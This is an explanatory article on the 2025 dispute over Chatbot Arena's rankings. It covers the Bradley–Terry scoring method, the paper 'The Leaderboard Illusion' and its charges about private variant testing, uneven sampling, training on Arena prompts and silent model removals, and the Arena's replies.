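# The Leaderboard Illusion: the 2025 dispute over how Chatbot Arena ranks AI models

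## What is Chatbot Arena, and what does the paper accuse it of?

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two AI chatbots without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the answer they prefer. The site uses the votes to rank the models. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities opened it in 2023 under the group name LMSYS. It later became LMArena, and in 2026 it became Arena.

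In April 2025, Singh, Nan and eleven other researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper argues that the Arena's practices let a few large companies rank higher than the quality of their models warrants. The organisers promised some changes and called several of the claims incorrect in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

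### From a vote to a rank

Each comparison on the site is called a battle. The visitor can type any prompt, since the Arena supplies no questions. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, and then votes by choosing a winner, declaring a tie, or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study that uses the Arena's votes, counts hiding the names as a strength of the data, because voters can't judge a model by its reputation.

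The designers chose comparisons over marks out of ten because thousands of strangers will not share a grading standard, but each can say which of two answers is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the team's own account of the method, reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. It also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. By the time of the dispute, the total had passed three million votes.

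A plain percentage of wins would make a poor ranking, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The Arena began with Elo ratings, the system from chess, which adjusts a player's number after each game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits people, who improve and decline. Most language models stay fixed after release, and the Arena holds the full record of battles, so the order of the games carries no information. For those reasons LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post from December of that year, announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor one fixed strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

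P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and the stronger model's chance rises towards 100% as the gap widens. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. A model that wins half its battles against strong opponents ranks above one that wins half against weak opponents. Shared opponents make it possible to rank two models that never met.

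Only the difference between two strengths appears in the formula, so the Arena is free to choose the scale. It publishes

Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × strength

which gives numbers in the range familiar from chess. The Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic", and it is, since it changes no prediction. It does make gaps easy to misread. On this scale a lead of 100 points means that the higher model should win about 64% of its battles with the lower one, counting ties as halves. A lead of 10 points means about 51.4%, and even 400 points leaves the weaker model one win in eleven. In the December 2023 table from LMSYS, GPT-4-Turbo stood at 1217 and Llama-2-70B-chat at 1069, a gap that corresponds to winning seven battles in ten. Claude 2.1 stood six points above a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is very nearly a coin toss.

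Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so the Arena gives it a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, typically, 95 out of 100 such ranges would contain the true score. New models with few votes have wide intervals. The intervals also affect the ranks. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues described, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Suppose model A scores 1300 and model B 1295, each give or take 10 points, while model C scores 1270, give or take 8. A and B share first place, and C comes third. In November 2025 the Arena replaced this rank with a raw rank, which orders models by score with no ties, and a "rank spread", which gives the best and worst places the intervals allow. A would now be first and B second, each with a spread of 1 to 2.

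This kind of interval accounts for chance variation in the votes for a model that was entered once. It doesn't account for other versions that the same company tried and dropped, and much of the dispute is about that omission.

The Arena pairs models unevenly. Chiang and colleagues proposed favouring the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce uncertainty. The current policy, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gives public models roughly equal chances of appearing but shows new and leading ones more often. The score calculation gives more weight to each vote from a rarely shown pair so that frequent pairs don't dominate. According to the policy, this keeps the scores unbiased however the site samples pairs. The weighting is a fair answer to the objection about uneven pairing, but the critics' complaint is wider than that.

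### Three assumptions

The paper says that the Arena breaks three conditions on which a Bradley–Terry ranking depends.

One is unbiased sampling, which means that each published score has to be a random draw from the scores the model could have got. If a company collects several noisy scores and publishes the highest, the published score will on average be higher than the true one.

The ranking method also assumes that conditions stay constant. It infers that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C, which holds only if all the comparisons test the same thing. But the mix of languages and topics on the Arena has changed over the years, and a model that has left the site keeps a score based on the old mix.

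The last condition is that the comparisons connect all the models. If the models fall into two groups that are never compared with each other, or if one group wins every battle against the other, no finite set of strengths fits the votes best, and a ranking across the two groups has no sound basis.

Chiang and colleagues did not assume that human votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Their error estimates remain valid when the model is only an approximation, provided there are enough votes. This partly answers the general complaint that people don't vote as neatly as the model assumes, but it doesn't address scores that a company chose not to publish, or two groups of models with no battles between them.

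### Why a company would care, and how the paper came about

Most tests of language models use a fixed list of questions with known answers. These questions can leak into training data, and many of the things people want from a chatbot have no answer key. The Arena offered fresh questions from real users and a single score for each model, which appealed to developers and reporters. Low (2024), introducing a Wall Street Journal report by Miles Kruppa, said the biggest companies followed the site obsessively. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the developer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being judged on its scores. He already had doubts before the paper appeared because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he preferred for daily work, ranked only twentieth.

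Cohere entered its Command R models in Chatbot Arena in March 2024 and Aya Expanse, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), in October. Its staff noticed that Aya Expanse seemed to appear in far fewer battles than proprietary models did. They asked the organisers why in November, and learned during those talks that some companies were privately testing several unreleased versions of a model. In December the Arena published a policy committing it to consistent sampling, which "The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests was partly prompted by Cohere's questions. The staff kept seeing uneven sampling and unfamiliar code names, and began a systematic study. LMArena answers that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

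The authors therefore have a stake in the outcome, which they disclose in the paper. Cohere competes on the ranking with the companies criticised in the paper, and the Allen Institute for AI, where another author works, has models there too. This is a reason to check the paper's choices of category and comparison carefully, but there is less reason to doubt the counts, many of which come from the Arena's own published tables. The organisers also have a stake, since their standing depends on the ranking's reputation.

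The evidence covers about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers (the companies and laboratories that submit models). The figures on data shares and removals are based on data from January 2024 to April 2025, though some of the vote records go back further.

| Data | Size | Period | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle records, public or shared with Cohere | 1.8 million battles | April 2023 to January 2025 | Shifts in the language of prompts |
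| Past versions of the ranking | 14,300 entries on 243 models | January 2024 to April 2025 | Data shares and removals |
| Battles that the authors ran themselves | 5,864 battles | January to March 2025 | Private versions and sampling rates |
| Prompts sent to Cohere's models | 197,217 single-turn conversations | November 2024 to April 2025 | Repeated prompts |

The most novel finding comes from the smallest of these sets. The Arena leaves private tests out of the data it releases, so the researchers ran about 150 battles a day and began each by asking the models who had made them. This should not have affected the scores, because the Arena discards votes from conversations that reveal a model's identity. When a model under a code name kept naming the same company, the researchers assigned it to that company. Models sometimes misreport their maker, so the count for any one company is an estimate.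 The three months were also unusual because they included Meta's preparations for Llama 4.

From this material the paper draws four charges:

1. A handful of providers could test many versions of a model under code names before release and publish only the score of the one they chose, with Meta testing 27 before Llama 4.
2. The Arena showed proprietary models in more battles than open ones, which gave their makers a much larger share of users' prompts and votes.
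3. Access to that data lets a provider fit its models to the Arena's prompts and gain there without a matching gain in general quality.
4. The Arena dropped open models from battles more often than proprietary ones, frequently without notice, and the removals make the ranking itself less reliable.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with a changed abstract. The April 2025 abstract named Meta, Google and OpenAI, while the conference version refers to "one provider" and "the top two providers". The conference version also specifies that the paper's largest number, a relative gain of up to 112% from training on Arena data, was measured on ArenaHard rather than "on the arena distribution", as the April abstract put it. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the site, with answers graded by an AI judge. LMArena had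 objected that no human voters took part in the experiment.

### Goodhart's law and three ways it could apply

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law now refers to the general problem that a measure becomes less useful when people aim at it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe it as the collapse of the link between a goal and its proxy, and sort the causes into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. On the Arena, the proxy is the score and the goal is something like usefulness to the people who will rely on the model. The setting as a whole is adversarial in their sense because companies with their own aims choose what to submit, knowing that the public will choose by score. Within this setting,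 a score could diverge from quality in three ways.

A provider might pick a score that is high by luck. If it enters ten identical copies of one model, their scores will differ slightly because different people voted on each, and the highest will be highest only by chance. This is the simplest form of regressional Goodhart: the measure equals the true value plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. Collecting new votes helps because the luck does not carry over to them. The expected boost from luck can be calculated.

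A provider might instead pick a version that is better only at winning votes. Willison mentions bulleted lists and answers of a particular length as features that voters seem to reward. If one of the ten versions writes that way, it will keep its high score after another hundred thousand votes. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is still regressional, but the gap between proxy and goal is now a lasting trait of the model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest are not the best. The problem becomes extremal when companies push the trait so far that it no longer tracks quality. LMArena sees the same process more favourably, and says that a good benchmark ought to help providers find their best model. Whether it does depends on how closely votes follow the other things people want from a model,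 which can't be determined from the votes alone.

A provider might also train on the Arena's own prompts, which would change the model rather than select among finished ones. This is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, in which someone with an incentive to raise a measure finds a cause of it that nobody had been working on before, and works on that. The name comes from a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Training on past prompts is like drilling a class on old exam papers, which raises marks but may or may not teach the subject. A test on material from outside the Arena would show whether the model had improved more generally.

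## How much can testing many private versions raise a score?

A provider needs several versions to choose from before it can pick a lucky score or the version that voters happen to like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted how many versions some companies had on the Arena in early 2025 and estimated how many points a provider could gain by choosing among them.

### Counting the private versions

The count comes from the researchers' own 5,864 battles, in which they asked the models who had made them. They then put a trivial question, such as the capital of England, so that the pair would tie. About 500 more battles in March 2025 covered the Arena's separate ranking for models that can read images. The answers pointed to these private versions:

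| Company | Main ranking | Found only on the image ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 0 |
| Unknown | 14 | 0 |

Most of the attributions look secure. A version called kronus named Meta 73 times, and one called enigma named Google 220 times. The evidence for others is weak. Seven of Meta's 27 versions were called unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, and the researchers got only 18 identifying answers from all seven, including just one each from two of them. Those answers named Llama, Meta's model family, but not the company that had trained the model. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so another company could have built on them, as Nvidia did with its two models in the same sample. Several of the Arena's own experimental systems answered that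 they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by code name. Without the seven unicorn-engine versions, Meta would still have 20, twice as many as Google.

The total is probably too low, given the 14 unknowns and the Arena's separate ranking for code, which the researchers didn't sample. They also suspect that the practice is older. In November 2024, a Gemini model from Google took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Gemini model had taken the lead by the 21st. The researchers doubt that a company could lead twice in a week without testing several versions at once. Their suspicion is reasonable, but these changes in ranking are much weaker evidence than the count.

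The researchers never saw the private scores, which the Arena sent only to the companies. So outsiders don't know how far apart Meta's versions scored, how many votes each received, or which of them were candidates for the same release. They know how many versions Meta tested, but they have to calculate how much choosing among them could raise its score.

### Was the practice secret, and could anyone use it?

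The paper describes an "unstated policy" that let a few preferred companies test many versions in parallel. The Arena replied that its rules were already public, and that any provider may submit as many versions as it likes if there is capacity.

Each side is partly right. In its March 2024 policy, last revised that May, LMSYS (2024) told providers that they could test an unreleased model under an anonymous label until its rating settled or they withdrew it. The organisers would privately send them the rating and up to 20% of the votes, and would list only released models on the public ranking. Anyone who read this could work out that some results would never appear. But the policy describes testing one model at a time and doesn't mention several versions of the same model. In its reply the Arena promised to make this explicit, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from later in 2025, has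 a new sentence allowing all providers to test "multiple variants of their models pre-release", which would have been unnecessary if the old text had been clear.

In defence of its record on equal access, the Arena says it had helped Cohere evaluate nine pre-release models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is limited evidence of equal access, partly because the comparison leaves out Meta. Cohere had also never tested privately before then, and it entered its four versions on the main ranking as experiments for the study. There's no evidence that the organisers turned a smaller company away, and large companies do build more models. But a company can't use private testing if it doesn't know about it, and the researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

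### The luck in the highest of several scores

Take a provider that enters one model. When the models in each battle are evenly matched, the standard error (the typical size of the error) of a Bradley–Terry strength is 2/√n after n votes. The Arena multiplies strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so on its scale

typical error ≈ 347/√n points

After 3,000 votes this comes to 6.3 points, and four times as many votes would halve it.

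Now let the provider enter N identical copies and publish the highest score. The paper approximates the average gain as

gain from luck ≈ typical error × √(2 ln N)

For 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, this gives 17.7 points. The approximation overestimates the gain unless N is enormous. The highest of 50 normally distributed errors is, on average, 2.25 times the typical error, or about 14 points. The Arena's own simulation, which started from real battle data, gave about 11 points, so the two sides roughly agree about identical copies. A model with a 14-point lead wins 52% of battles. Few users would notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded ranking.

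The gain is larger for scores based on fewer votes. The Arena used to announce a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Under its April 2026 policy, the minimum is 1,000 votes, though models typically have more, and the Arena labels these scores preliminary until new votes come in. At 1,000 votes, the typical error is 11 points, and the highest score among 50 identical copies would be about 25 points too high on average.

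### An example with 27 versions

Suppose a company tests 27 versions, as Meta did, and each receives 3,000 votes. If all 27 are identical, the highest score will be about 13 points too high on average, purely by luck.

Real candidates differ, because developers vary the training data and settings. Suppose the versions' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, so that about two-thirds of them lie within 20 points of the company's average. The observed scores now vary through both skill and luck, with a combined standard deviation of

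√(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21 points

The highest of 27 draws is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 42 points above the company's average version. Differences in skill account for 400 of the 440 units of variance, or 91%, and for the same share of the winner's lead.

| 27 versions, 3,000 votes each | Winner's lead over the average version | Real skill at winning votes | Luck |
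|---|---|---|---|
| Identical versions | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| True scores vary by 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

Luck plays a smaller part when the versions differ, because a strong version will often win without it.

If the Arena then collects another 3,000 votes on the published model and pools them with the old ones, the average error from selection halves, from 13 points to about 6 for identical versions and from 4 to 2 for different ones. After 27,000 new votes, a tenth of the error is left, but the 38 points of skill remain.

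The two sides are therefore partly measuring different things. The Arena compares the published score with the published model's true score, and it is correct that the error is small and fades. The researchers compare the published score with what the company's average version would have scored. They are correct that this gap never closes, but they call all of it selection bias, when most of it in this example is a true difference between versions.

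The Arena's defence, that a benchmark should help providers find their best model, is weaker if only some providers get that help. In one of the paper's simulations, a company with weaker versions on average tests many of them and overtakes a stronger rival that enters just one. Using the numbers above, if the rival's versions were 20 points better on average and it picked its entry without Arena votes, it would start about 22 points behind and still be 18 behind no matter how many new votes were cast. The ranking would correctly show which published model wins more votes, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a ranking of the companies' abilities. Developers usually finish with several candidates that do well at different tasks, so the rival may well have had a version that voters would have preferred.

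The 38 points also measure skill at winning votes, and Goodhart's law is a reason not to assume that all of it is usefulness.

### The disputed chart

Much of the public argument was about a chart that appeared to show a gain of 100 points. For each number of imaginary versions from 1 to 50, the researchers drew one score per version from a normal distribution centred on 1200 and kept the highest. They repeated this 100 times and plotted the average.

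In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena objected that the simulation contained no battles and no Bradley–Terry calculation, so the size of the gain came entirely from the spread the researchers had chosen. It also complained that they had mixed real differences between versions with random error. The objection about the spread is sound, because doubling the spread would have doubled the gain regardless of the Arena's actual results. But the Arena's alternative simulation used identical submissions, which amounts to choosing a spread of zero, and a developer would have no reason to test 50 versions of a model if it expected them all to be the same.

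An appendix to the May 2025 revision of the paper treats the two cases separately. For 50 versions, it estimates a gain of 17.7 points if the versions are identical and about 56 if their true scores vary by 20 points. The researchers consider differing versions more realistic and say they include identical ones for completeness. Their estimate of 56 is somewhat high, again because of the approximation, and the exact average is about 47.

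The revision also gives inconsistent figures for the gain. It is about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary box and the main text, but 50 points from 20 versions in the appendix, which describes the same chart. They can't both be right, because the expected highest score among 20 versions drawn from the same distribution is higher than among 10. A gain of 100 from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 requires about 27. With a standard deviation of 65, two versions picked at random would differ by 73 points on average, half the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat in December 2023. That seems far too much for the final candidates in the development of a single model, so the appendix's figure is easier to believe.

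### A test on the live site

In March 2025 Cohere entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small model that can read images, without telling the organisers they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers entered only two copies to limit how much of the voters' time they used.

The paper offers this as a conservative estimate of what a company can gain from multiple entries. The Arena replied that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals it had given them. It put these at 27 points either way for the higher score and about 20 for the lower, which it gives as 1054. The intervals overlap widely. They imply typical errors of about 14 and 10 points, so two identical models would score 17 or more points apart about one time in three. Singh, Nan and colleagues still used the test in their NeurIPS 2025 slides to show that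 retracting scores skews them upwards. One pair of scores can't establish the size of the gain, but the test does illustrate how it arises, since with errors of this size a company that published the better of two identical copies would gain about 7 points on average.

The Arena also saw no evidence that the ranks would differ. Under its rule at the time, models with overlapping confidence intervals could share a rank, so the two copies might have been tied. But one copy would have been five places above the other if they were ordered by score alone.

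Cohere's other pair, two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, is more informative. Both were finalists according to the company's internal tests, and each was slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If these scores were about as noisy as those of the 8B pair, two identical models would differ by that much only about one time in 40, so at least some of the gap is probably real. Cohere's choice of which finalist to publish could have changed its score by nearly 40 points. A gap of this size would be typical if finalists' true scores had a standard deviation of about 30 points, which is close to the appendix's 27 and well below 65. This is only one pair, but it is the most direct evidence available of how much versions of the same model can differ.

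### Hidden tries and lucky winners on other rankings

Later researchers studied similar problems on tests with fixed questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) consider an outsider who sees a company's published score and a rival's, but doesn't know how many versions the company tried. They calculate how many versions the company could have tried before its published lead stops being good evidence that any of them beats the rival. This doesn't require guessing how many it actually tried.

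The gain from testing many private versions depends on how similar they are. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right on a fixed test, so each extra version adds less chance of a lucky result than an unrelated model would. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity should reduce the gain less on the Arena, where different people with different prompts vote on each version.

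Even someone who has all the versions can easily mismeasure how similar they are. Yang and Chen compared five versions of a small Qwen model on two tests. When they pooled all the questions, the correlation between versions was 0.90. When they averaged the two test scores, as many rankings do, it was 0.46. The average gives a maths test of 1,319 questions as much weight as a general test of 14,042, and the shorter test is much noisier, so it accounted for 91% of the random variation. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they treated the general test's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample.

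They then checked the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests, by measuring each model's lead over the next one in the ranking. Of 394 leads, 391 were too small to be good evidence that the higher-ranked model was better, even if every company had tried only one version. The median lead was about a sixth of its standard error. Hidden tries could matter only for the other three leads. The third-placed model's lead, for example, is no longer good evidence if the company tried three or more versions. The method doesn't cover a company that uses the results of early versions to design later ones. The 27-version example has the same limitation, which matters on the Arena because providers receive their private scores and can act on them.

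Luck can also inflate the top score in a ranking when no results are hidden. If many models have similar ability, the one in first place was probably lucky, an effect known as the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of this effect by repeatedly drawing a random sample of a test's tasks, ranking all the models on the sample, and measuring how far the winner's score falls on the full test. They scale the average drop to the size of the full test and subtract it from the leader's score. To check the method, they picked winners on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 percentage points to 0.7.

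Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with 173 entries, it lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on that test rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than the 0.9-point correction. The data were not enough to rank the 13 models in the leading group against one another.

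The same reasoning applies to the Arena's public scores. Even if the Arena published every private result, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends, the model in first place would still tend to have been lucky. But new votes keep correcting the leader's score, whereas a lucky score on a fixed test stays until someone changes the questions.

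## Did large companies get more battles and data, and did it help them?

Private testing also gives companies data, because a model receives a real user's prompt each time it appears in a battle. A company collects more prompts if it has more versions on the site or if the Arena shows its models more often. Two of the charges in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are about who received this data and whether it helped them.

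### Who got the data

The researchers estimated each provider's share from the battle counts in the Arena's past rankings. OpenAI's models had 20.4% of the data and Google's had 19.2%. The shares by licence were:

| Licence group | Models | Share of data | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

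Each battle sends the same prompt to two models, so the three million votes correspond to about six million prompts received. OpenAI's share was roughly 1.2 million. The other model in a battle was often a competitor's, so no company had exclusive access to its share.

Arena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, while Arena's own statistics put it at 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". The lower figure covers only models with permissive licences. It leaves out Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which anyone can download but only under restrictions, and which the researchers count separately as open-weight. The two groups together make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

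The Arena's 41% is probably a share of places in battles, like the researchers' figure, although LMArena (2025) described it as the proportion of battles "involving an open model". If open models filled 38.6% of the places at random, about 62% of battles, not 41%, would include at least one.

Neither number is a good measure of large companies' share, because Meta and Google make some of the most popular open models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, while Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley together had about 0.9%. These figures don't depend on how anyone defines "open", and they probably understate the largest companies' share because the published counts omit private tests.

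### Why some providers got more

"The Leaderboard Illusion" gives four causes for the gap in data between companies, including the number of private variants each one tests. When Cohere went from one variant to three for the study, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The Arena also shows some models more often than others, and it retires models, which then collect no more data.

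The remaining cause is hosting. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the Arena sends to that model. If a third party runs the model, its developer must use public data or ask the Arena for up to 20% of the model's battles. But hosting doesn't reveal the votes, so even OpenAI would need the Arena's help to learn which answers had won.

For the sampling rates, the researchers used the battles they had run themselves in early 2025. They took each provider's highest rate for any one model on any one day, using only days with at least 100 battles. These are some of the peaks:

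| Provider | Model | Date | Battles | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 28 February | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| Google | enigma (private) | 31 January | 52 of 152 | 34% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private) | 28 February | 22 of 100 | 22% |
| Meta | gaia (private) | 19 March | 27 of 151 | 18% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 20 January | 24 of 182 | 13% |
| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear (private) | 21 February | 18 of 165 | 11% |
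| Allen AI | Tulu 3 8B | 17 January | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private) | 9 March | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

Each rate is a rough estimate because there were so few battles a day. GPT-4.5's true rate could have been from about 25% to 44%, and the Reka model's from 1% to 8%. Providers with many models also had more chances to reach a high peak. But chance can't plausibly explain a tenfold difference. On the day of Google's peak, another of its private models appeared in 36 of the 152 battles. Those two models and two of Google's public models filled 106 of the 304 places in that day's battles, or 35%.

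These figures are peaks, so they are a poor guide to a model's usual rate. They also correlate only loosely with a model's licence. DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's phi-4, which anyone can download, both reached 13%, while Claude 3 Opus, an older proprietary model, never passed 2% on the days counted. Cohere's public Aya Expanse models peaked at 4%, well below Cohere's private variants.

LMArena said it showed some models more often because visitors want to use the best models and be among the first to try new ones, and because a new model needs votes before its score settles. The second reason is statistically sound. Favouring the best models is mainly a way to keep visitors coming, although the extra votes also help separate close rivals at the top. The researchers saw no evidence that the Arena was using the uncertainty-based method that Chiang and colleagues proposed, and want it to return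 to that method.

Newness alone doesn't explain the sampling rates. In March 2025, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Allen AI's OLMo 2 32B were both new open models, but Gemma's rate reached 10.6% and OLMo's 3.3%. The Arena says it favours strong models regardless of who made them, which could explain the difference, but we can't tell from one pair of models whether Gemma was sampled more because of its strength or its maker. The Arena reweights votes when it calculates scores, so the main harm from uneven sampling is that some providers get less data than others.

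### Does training on Arena data help?

To test whether Arena data helped, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model, used for Cohere's Command family, three times. Each run lasted 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step. The runs differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena data, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, multilingual, maths and coding tasks.

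Each model then answered ArenaHard's 500 English prompts, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's figure of 112% is the relative increase in the model's win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%. If human voters had produced the same win rates, the gain would equal about 200 Arena points, and the first 30% of Arena data would account for about 150 of them.

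But no human voters took part, as the Arena pointed out. The researchers answer that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That figure describes how well the test orders a range of existing models, and doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena prompts will do as well with human voters as with GPT-4o. Optimizing for a measure can make it less reliable, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The Arena is right that the experiment doesn't establish a 112% gain, or any particular gain, on its own ranking. It would still be surprising if a change this large on the Arena's own prompts did nothing for human votes.

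The MMLU scores are weaker evidence that the gain was specific to the Arena. MMLU has around 14,000 questions, so the drop from 66.5% to 65.9% could be chance. The drop to 64.4% is probably real, but the model with the most Arena data scored higher than that. More importantly, MMLU tests whether a model can pick the right answer from a list, and a model could become much better at open-ended conversation without improving its MMLU score. Singh and colleagues concluded in their NeurIPS slides that more data "enables overfitting to the Arena". To support that, they would need another test of open-ended conversation, with prompts from people who don't use the Arena.

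The comparison with zero Arena data also exaggerates what a smaller company loses. By April 2025 the Arena had publicly released 1.5 million prompts. A small company's disadvantage is the difference between those prompts and the larger, fresher supply that OpenAI or Google receives, and the experiment didn't measure this. The researchers call their estimate conservative because they did no tuning and some companies may have five to ten times as much data. More data might help, although going from 30% to 70% Arena data added much less than going from zero to 30%.

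The experiment also doesn't show that any large company trained on its Arena prompts. The researchers think it likely, because a high rank is valuable. They add that a company could benefit without training on the prompts directly, for example by using them to decide how much maths or code to include in its training data, or by creating synthetic examples based on them.

### Prompts that come back

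Although Chatbot Arena is a live test, some prompts recur, which could make it easier to prepare for. Among the prompts that Cohere's models received, the researchers found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Counting close paraphrases raised this to 9%. Across the whole collection, removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025.

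Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covered 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and emphasised the new prompts more. It used a looser definition of similarity and found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day. Many of the repeats were greetings or favourite trick questions, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Others came from users trying the same prompt on several pairs of models in one day.

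A company would gain little by memorising answers to repeats of this kind. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) had already described a step that removes overused prompts, so that common greetings don't skew the ranking. Even without that step, the gain would be limited. Suppose that repeats made up 7.3% of a month's battles and a model won all of them instead of half. Its win rate against equal opponents would rise from 50% to about 53.7%, a gain of about 25 rating points. The actual gain would be smaller, because no model could win every repeat.

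A company could gain more by learning Arena users' distinctive habits, both in the questions they ask and in the answers they like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentions a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company whose customers mostly need help with contracts or invoices would learn little about those customers from such prompts.

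### Models that disappeared

Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles. The Arena's public code listed only 47 models as retired. The researchers describe all 205 as silently removed, but the percentages in their appendix imply a smaller number. These are the whole numbers that fit them:

| Licence group | Public models | Nearly inactive | Nearly inactive and unlisted |
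|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 120 | 96 (80%) | 60 (50%) |
| Open-weight | 82 | 73 (89%) | 71 (87%) |
| Open-source | 41 | 36 (88%) | 36 (88%) |
| All | 243 | 205 (84%) | 167 (69%) |

So 205 models were inactive in total, and about 167 of them were missing from the list. This also matches the paper's statement that 64% of the silent removals were open models. The main text appears to swap the inactive shares, giving 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source ones. The abstract's count of open-weight models is one higher than these percentages allow. These discrepancies don't change the overall pattern.

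The difference in overall removal rates is modest, and the rates would have been about equal if ten more proprietary models had gone inactive. The researchers also don't adjust the rates for a model's age or score, so a rule that retired old and weak models of every kind might have produced the same gap.

The difference in how often removals were listed is much larger. Half of the removed proprietary models were not listed, compared with 87% of the open ones. Companies sometimes shut down their old models, which forces the Arena to retire them. This may explain why a larger share of proprietary removals were listed.

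The Arena's policy allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were two newer models in the same series "and/or" if more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. The researchers found this policy impossible to audit because it was unclear whether a model had to meet both conditions, or what "price" meant for models that the Arena hosted for free. They also found that some inactive models didn't meet the criteria.

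### Can removing one model reorder the others?

A retired model's old results still affect the scores of the models it played, even as users' prompts change. Prompts in Russian, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

The researchers simulated the problem with four imaginary models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Most prompts in the first 1,000 battles were of the first kind, and most in the next 1,000 were of the second. Model D was poor at the first kind, losing to B 90% of the time, but much better at the second, beating B 80% of the time and C 90% of the time.

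If D leaves halfway through the 2,000 battles, its record is mostly losses, because it misses the later wins that would have made up for many of them. B and C keep their early wins over D and never face it at the task it is good at. A also loses out, because it would have beaten D easily in the later battles. With the paper's win rates and every pair meeting equally often, the ranking changes from A, B, D, C to B, A, C, D, even though no model has become better or worse.

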